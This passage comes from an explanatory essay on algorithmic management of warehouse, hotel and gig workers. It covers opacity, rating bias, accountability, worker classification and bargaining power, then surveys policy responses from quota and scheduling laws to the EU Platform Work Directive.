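The warehouse study partly contradicts the premise that workers can't see the data. Amazon's workers can watch their own rate on a screen all day, and one wished she couldn't see it. But they lacked an explanation of the system. Some didn't know at first that it was tracking them, and many relied on online forums to work out its rules.

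They could contest errors too, but only by persuading a manager. The system recorded one woman as being on a break for an hour while she was working. She cleared it up, which she credited to having "a decent relationship with management", but said it could cause problems for other people. Cheon and Erickson conclude that managers, who can edit the records, were the main source of unpredictability for these workers. This kind of arbitrary power is older than algorithmic management.

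Records can also help workers. At the hotel Spektor and colleagues visited, a guest reported a missing suitcase. The front office manager used the app to find the employee who had handled the bags, and that employee said they were all there. The guest then found the suitcase in the car.

Companies defend secrecy on the ground that their systems are trade secrets, Tech Brew reports. They also worry that workers who understand a system will manipulate it. That worry has some basis, since the barcode trick depends on knowing what the scanner measures, but the warehouse workers learned the tricks anyway. Secrecy also harms people who have done nothing wrong, because it's hard to defend yourself against a suspicion if you don't know what prompted it. In 2020, drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola went to court in the Netherlands over a "fraud probability score" that could affect their pay.

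Opacity about pay is well documented on gig platforms. Human Rights Watch examined seven of them, including Uber, DoorDash and Instacart, and found that all except Amazon Flex used opaque and constantly changing algorithms. In the OECD survey of conventional firms, 27% of managers who used the tools said they couldn't follow the software's logic. This leaves them unable to explain its decisions to the workers affected.

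### Bias and the claim of objectivity

Customer ratings can bring customers' prejudices into decisions about a worker's job. Suppose a hypothetical driver would average 4.8 stars if every passenger were fair-minded. If one passenger in ten is prejudiced and takes off two stars, the average falls to 4.6, below the 4.7 that worried the drivers Lee and colleagues studied. The company hasn't discriminated on purpose, and may not know that anyone has, because it sees only the low score.

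Defenders of these systems counter that software decides more consistently and objectively than a supervisor with favourites. The OECD raises this as a possible benefit, and 60% of managers in its survey said the tools had improved their decisions. But those managers were judging their own decisions, and they attributed the improvement to having more information, speed and autonomy, none of which makes a decision fair. When asked specifically about bias, American managers commonly thought the tools reduced it, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or a net increase.

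Consistency can also be a flaw, as when a quota treats a clean room and a glitter-covered one alike. "The phone doesn't know how dirty the room is," Nuñez told Proof News.

Neither side has much evidence here. The survey recorded managers' opinions and didn't compare the scores of different groups of workers. Mateescu and Nguyen claim only that ratings "can introduce" bias. The mechanism is convincing, but this evidence doesn't establish how often workers lose their jobs because of it.

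### Accountability

Mateescu and Nguyen say that algorithmic management can distance companies from the effects of their choices. For example, someone at a company decides how low a driver's rating may fall before the driver loses access to the app. But the driver deals only with the app, and can easily conclude that the passengers or "the algorithm" made the decision.

Contracts can further distance a company from the workers it monitors. Amazon uses AI cameras to watch delivery drivers who are employed by "delivery service partners" rather than by Amazon. Equitable Growth argues that this lets Amazon avoid direct responsibility for the drivers' pay and conditions while it monitors them minute by minute.

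Managers see the problem too. In the OECD survey, nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools reported at least one concern, though no single concern was reported by a majority. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and 27% thought the tools didn't adequately protect workers' health. Managers have good reason to like the software, so their doubts are harder to dismiss than complaints on a workers' forum.

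Almost 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, but the survey didn't measure whether the safeguards worked. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that firms mostly consult managers.

### Control without employment

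Mateescu and Nguyen also argue that algorithmic management makes it easier for companies to classify workers as contractors and avoid paying for standard benefits. Employers traditionally hired supervisors to make sure work was done properly, and a supervisor giving orders is good evidence that the people taking them are employees. A platform can supervise work without a human supervisor by setting the price, following the job by GPS and having the customer grade the result. Equitable Growth's *Automated and algorithmic management is already here* makes the same case and stresses that customers do part of the managing for free.

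Workers' rights depend heavily on whether they are classified as employees or contractors. Human Rights Watch notes that contractors in the US generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay, unemployment insurance or paid sick leave. In exchange, they are supposed to be free to negotiate their pay, but all seven platforms the group studied set rates unilaterally.

Under the main US wage law, control over the work is one factor in deciding whether someone is an employee. A 2024 federal regulation counted technological monitoring, such as GPS tracking, as control even if the business did nothing else. Econlib's *Algorithmic Management, Monitoring, and Control* objects that control traditionally required the business to instruct workers, prevent them from doing something, or punish them.

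This seems right about monitoring alone. A restaurant that tracks its courier on a map isn't directing the courier. But this hardly weakens Mateescu and Nguyen's account, because the platforms they describe also impose penalties. Cutting off a driver with a low rating is punishment in the traditional sense. Nudges are harder to classify, since "Are you sure you want to go offline?" is not an order, but not quite a neutral question either.

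Woodcock (2021), in *The Limits of Algorithmic Management*, reverses the explainers' account of cause and effect. A platform that called its couriers in for disciplinary meetings would start to look like an employer and risk a legal challenge, so it has to rely on targets and nudges, backed by the threat of deactivation. In Woodcock's account, the software substitutes for powers the company gave up when it chose to use contractors. Both accounts can be true, but Woodcock's implies that platforms have less control than an ordinary employer in some respects, a possibility the explainers don't consider.

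### Does bargaining power follow?

Woodcock thinks critics who focus on data overstate the power of these systems, much as the platforms do in their marketing. Deliveroo, the food delivery platform, has very few managers overseeing its riders. This saves money, but it leaves the company with hardly anyone who can intervene when the riders go on strike.

Woodcock also doubts that access to data would change much. Woodcock and a Deliveroo rider had earlier collected their own data on the work, and it mostly confirmed the low pay and risks that riders already knew about. Woodcock accepts that data could help someone challenge an automated decision, but thinks it takes organised workers to make a company change. Organising can fail too, as the Instacart walkout did.

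A union with about 60,000 members in Las Vegas and Reno hotels took its complaints about the HotSOS app to the big employers in 2019. Over about a dozen meetings, housekeepers explained that the app had them crossing the building all day and was wasting the hotels' money. Proof News reports that by late 2022, major Las Vegas employers had agreed to keep housekeepers mostly near their stations and let them choose the order of their rooms. The union also got the app's GPS switched off, although the app still times each room.

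The information asymmetry in this dispute partly favoured the workers, because housekeepers knew something that the hotels, with all their data, apparently hadn't noticed. But resolving the dispute took three years and a powerful union, and only about 10% of American workers belong to a union. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action in the Amazon warehouses. They suggest that individual metrics encourage workers to rely on individual tricks, and that Amazon works hard to prevent unions from forming, which would weaken workers even without scanners.

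Other research also suggests that the outcome depends on workers' influence. A Norwegian survey by Hilde Nagell, summarised by FEPS, linked algorithmic management to less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress, but found that these effects weren't inevitable and varied with workplace conditions. In an experiment Milanez ran at three German manufacturing firms, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design for a management system that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. However, the system was only simulated, and German works councils have legal rights that Uber drivers lack.

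The strongest case for a general shift in power concerns pay. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) draws on several years of fieldwork with on-demand workers to argue that using data to set pay undermines their economic stability and their chances of moving to better jobs. The workers in the study were organising against the platforms, so they probably weren't representative of on-demand workers.

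Mateescu and Nguyen's conclusion is an inference, though a reasonable one for gig workers. The warehouse and hotel studies document workers losing discretion and facing heavy pressure, but they didn't measure bargaining power before and after employers adopted the software. To do that, researchers would need to track pay and conditions at similar workplaces that adopted the same system, some with a union and some without.

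## Policy responses in 2019 and since

In 2019 Mateescu and Nguyen described the problem in much more detail than any remedy. In the executive summary that the P2P Foundation reproduces, they named no law and mentioned only "debates over employee classification". In her LSE article, Nguyen mentioned the lawsuits over fingerprint time clocks and calls in the US and Europe for stronger consumer data rights. She asked for a "broader framework" for the workplace that would balance companies' economic interests with workers' personal and economic ones.

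Almost any policy could fit that description. The framework might let workers see their data, restrict what employers do with it, or forbid employers to collect it at all. Mateescu's *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023) compared these options, along with what workers can do for themselves. Worker datafication means turning work and workers into data that someone can store, analyse and act on.

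### Rights over one's own data

Many privacy laws rely on consent, which protects workers poorly. In *The Constant Boss* (2021), Nguyen drew on conversations with workers, unions and privacy organisations, and found that workers know little about how companies track them or use the data. Workers can't meaningfully consent to practices they don't know about. Telling them more would only partly help, because they may lose their jobs if they refuse. Mateescu calls workers "captive populations" whose employment contracts amount to consent.

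In 2021, Nguyen called for stronger data protection for workers as well as consumers. She also wanted policymakers to look beyond bias to other harms, such as a faster pace of work and costs that employers shift onto workers.

Most American workers don't have even the data rights that consumers have. Kim and Leavitt found that 18 of 19 recent state data laws exclude workers, according to Practice Source's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers*. The exception is California's law, which lets employees of large businesses see their data, correct or delete it, and stop the employer from selling it.

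These rights are most useful when the data is wrong. A right to correct the record would have helped the Amazon worker whose scanner wrongly showed her on an hour's break. But seeing the data would not help a picker whose rate is accurately recorded as 380 items an hour against a target of 420.

Illinois has a narrower law on biometric data. Workers have won cases under it, including one against a logistics company that collected fingerprints through time clocks without notifying employees or getting their consent. An employer can meet the notice and consent requirements with a form and continue collecting fingerprints.

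Mateescu objects to individual data rights mainly because they may not give workers the power to change a decision. She quotes the research institute AI Now, which argued that telling workers an algorithm has lowered their wages is no substitute for rules that set wages fairly. The rights also burden workers, who may have to piece together an employer's practices from a contract, terms and conditions and several formal notices, usually without paid time to do it.

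*Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, makes a similar case against the EU's data laws, which are much stronger than most American ones. It argues that these laws treat workers as free agents even though employment law subordinates them to the firm. It also points out that management software often evaluates workers by comparing them with one another, so a worker whose target depends on how fast everyone else works can't learn from their own file how it was set.

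By 2025 Nguyen herself was pointing to the limits of data protection. *The “Privacy” Trap*, a policy brief she co-wrote (Longiaru, Negrón and colleagues, 2025), warns that companies can use "privacy-preserving" AI to analyse data at scale and make predictions without touching personal data. For example, a delivery company might predict the lowest fee that couriers in a district will accept, and pay them less as a result, without keeping a file on any of them.

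### Limits on quotas and schedules

The next group of laws restricts what employers do, regardless of what data they hold. California and New York have limited warehouse quotas and barred employers from firing workers for missing quotas that interfere with bathroom and rest breaks. Mateescu presents these laws as a response to Amazon, whose warehouse injury rates far exceed the industry average.

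The ban on firing protects breaks, but limiting the pace of work would require separate regulation. Suppose a warehouse expects 420 items an hour over an eight-hour shift, or 3,360 in all, with no allowance for breaks. A picker who takes 30 minutes of breaks has to handle 448 an hour for the rest of the shift. The warehouse couldn't fire a picker for failing to keep that up, but it could comply with the ban by cutting the total to 3,150, which is still 420 for every hour worked.

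Fair Workweek laws apply the same approach to scheduling. San Francisco passed the first in 2015, and eight other municipalities and one state have followed, according to the Shift Project's *How Well is Fair Workweek Working* (2026). The details vary, but employers generally have to post schedules two weeks ahead and pay workers extra for later changes. They must also offer spare shifts to current staff before hiring anyone new, and leave at least 9 to 11 hours between shifts on consecutive days.

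The laws seem to work, at least in part. The Shift Project reviewed the rigorous studies and found that they can broadly reduce short-notice schedules and on-call shifts. The evidence for most of the other policies here is weaker, and few of them have been evaluated.

### What happened when software had to follow the law

Software vendors now sell compliance with these laws as a product feature. Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, looked at the websites of 38 scheduling products and found that 32 advertised help with labour laws. They also interviewed 38 people between November 2022 and August 2023: 8 regulators, 6 lawyers who defend employers, 4 worker advocates, 7 managers who make schedules and 13 workers in shops and restaurants.

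Some of the trouble came from the rules themselves. Employers must give new staff a good-faith estimate of their hours, but the law doesn't specify how far the real schedule can differ from it. One regulator who received these estimates "never knew what to do with" them. The duty to offer shifts to current staff was awkward because hiring and scheduling were in separate parts of the software, and neither the vendors nor their lawyer knew where to put the rule.

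Employers' lawyers wanted more detailed guidance, but regulators had sometimes withheld it because they expected companies to search it for loopholes. Both positions are reasonable, but vendors still had to write the software, and in practice they guessed what the rules required or asked the employer's own lawyers.

The products had their own faults. One manager's software marked shifts that were too close together with a very small triangle, which she sometimes overlooked, and she wished it would block those schedules instead. Another app's first screen asked workers who stayed more than 15 minutes late to waive the premium they were owed, and only those who declined saw the option to accept it. The regulator told the vendor that this was cheating.

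Managers could also get around software that worked properly. Regulators saw managers choose whichever reason for a schedule change avoided the premium. Some managers told staff not to count on the posted schedule, which made the two weeks' notice useless even though the records showed it had been given.

Enforcement depends on that record. In Seattle, an employer that wants to avoid the premium has to talk to the worker one-on-one as well as get consent. One regulator had seen software apply the exemption because a worker had signed next to a box, though workers never mentioned any such conversation. Regulators had to collect text messages and testimony to check. Even the ordinary data was hard to use, because schedules often didn't match timesheets and the spelling of names varied between systems. Some agencies had data analysts to sort this out, but newer ones often didn't.

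Bad software can harm employers too. A family that ran a franchise bought compliance software its corporate office had recommended, and then received more violations than in all its previous years in business. A regulator remembered the franchisee crying on the phone.

Lynn and colleagues didn't interview any vendors, and 38 interviews can't show how common each failure is. The Shift Project's findings suggest that the failures don't cancel out the benefits of the laws. But the interviews point to a risk for anyone drafting rules on algorithmic management. If the same software applies the rule and keeps the evidence, a regulator can end up checking the employer's account against the employer's own records.

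### What employers object to

The employers' lawyers in the study complained mostly about rules that don't fit a busy shop. A worker who takes on a last-minute shift has to consent before it starts. One lawyer said that in a fast-food restaurant with a queue out of the door, nobody will take a cook off the line to tap a screen. Another lawyer thought the problem was operational and that better technology wouldn't solve it.

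Premium pay can also produce odd results. One lawyer described workers who ask to leave early and still get paid for the full shift. At $15 an hour, someone who leaves an eight-hour shift after six hours would receive $120 for $90 of work. The software would record a schedule change by the employer, who might then owe a premium as well. The laws generally exempt changes the worker asked for, but the employer then has to prove who asked. When one vendor added a menu where workers could pick the reason for a change, regulators called it coercive.

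Differing local rules also raise costs for vendors. One regulator doubted that any company would write special software for a city as small as Hoboken. A single national rule would help, but it could well be weaker than the local ones.

A worker advocate thought the software answered some of these complaints, since a working product makes it harder for businesses to argue that compliance is impossible. That is a fair point about posting schedules, but the software doesn't help the cook on the line.

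### Audits and bans

Some regulators want independent experts to check the software. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools and to tell job-seekers about them. Civil rights groups object that the final version leaves out protected characteristics such as age and disability, contains major loopholes and gives applicants little useful information. Mateescu worries more broadly about "ethics-washing", where a company completes the procedure but changes nothing. A system that treats all workers equally badly, for example by setting a quota that no one can meet safely, would also pass a bias audit.

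The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls for a law banning some data practices. In Dubal's account, companies such as Uber use drivers' data to work out how little pay each will accept. Dubal would ban this because making the calculation more accurate or transparent wouldn't make it fair. A ban goes further than data minimisation, which EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026) recommends to the states. Minimisation allows employers to collect whatever they reasonably need for a stated purpose.

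Mateescu also argues for bans because some tools rest on a false premise. German journalists tested software that judged candidates' personalities from video interviews and found that wearing glasses or a headscarf completely changed the result. More data might make such a tool more consistent, but would also make it look more respectable.

She does not object directly to bans, but her examples suggest an objection. Workers have used pay data to expose bad pay systems, so a broad ban on collecting it could also remove their evidence. Dubal's proposal is safer if it forbids the personalised pay formula but still allows pay data to be collected. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank that favours wider use of workplace technology, objects to treating all monitoring alike. It wants a federal framework that separates protective tools from invasive ones, and flexible safety rules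 that specify outcomes. That distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because an employer can use the same fatigue-detecting wristband to protect a worker and to justify dismissing them.

### Unions and workers' own data

A union can negotiate rules for one employer without waiting for a legislature. The Teamsters established that UPS can't discipline workers based on data alone and has to tell them what it collects. UPS can still track drivers, but a manager needs other evidence before disciplining one for an unexplained stop. In their 2023 talks, the Teamsters also sought advance warning of new technology such as driverless vehicles.

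Mateescu reports doubts within the labour movement about focusing on data. In a survey of British union members, some saw the turn to data rights as a symptom of weakening labour relations. The researcher Lina Dencik warns against focusing on technology and neglecting the power behind it.

Workers without a union can still collect data themselves. When Shipt switched to a less transparent pay formula, researchers at MIT and the group Coworker.org built a tool that gathered screenshots of workers' pay stubs to find out how the formula worked. A worker with only their own pay stubs could not have told a change in the formula from a bad week.

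Such projects take continuous effort, and companies can obstruct them. DoorDash workers used an app called Para to see tips that DoorDash didn't show them before they accepted an order. In 2021, during a strike over low pay and tips, DoorDash changed its code and cut Para off. Companies can also use privacy as an argument against organisers. Amazon, for example, put up posters warning warehouse staff that the union was collecting their personal information.

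Employers can also use data to find and discourage union supporters. Whole Foods kept a heat map of stores it considered at risk of unionising, based partly on their racial diversity. In a 2022 memo, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, expressed concern that intrusive surveillance could interfere with that right. Mateescu mentions a Senate bill, the Stop Bosses Spying Act, that would have prohibited companies from using surveillance to monitor organising.

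### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU has gone furthest, though mainly for gig workers. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive covers about 43 million people who work through apps, according to a figure cited in Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). Its main requirements, as listed in the Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), are that platforms tell workers about their automated systems, give them access to human review of significant decisions, and let them contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive also includes measures to help determine whether someone is an employee.

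These rights address several complaints Mateescu and Nguyen made in 2019. A driver who loses access to an app could learn which factors went into the decision, ask a person to review it, and dispute the result. How much this helps depends on the reviewer, since a platform could formally comply with the kind of "symbolic" human decision that Atkinson and Collins described at Uber.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, identifies the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Around half of the others were debating bills just before the deadline. Unions warn that some countries plan to use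 the new legislation to weaken their existing labour laws.

Germany was among the countries that acted late, although its upper house, the Bundesrat, had called on the government to present a bill in time and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support banning subcontracted labour there. They are concerned that a rider can have an employment contract with a subcontractor while the platform manages the work through its app. Classifying that rider correctly as an employee wouldn't make the platform responsible.

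Workers outside the platforms have less protection. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* offers guidance on algorithmic management. The EU's AI Act is binding and treats many systems for managing workers as high-risk, but The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Warehouse pickers in Europe may therefore wait at least another year for protections that food couriers in Italy should already have.
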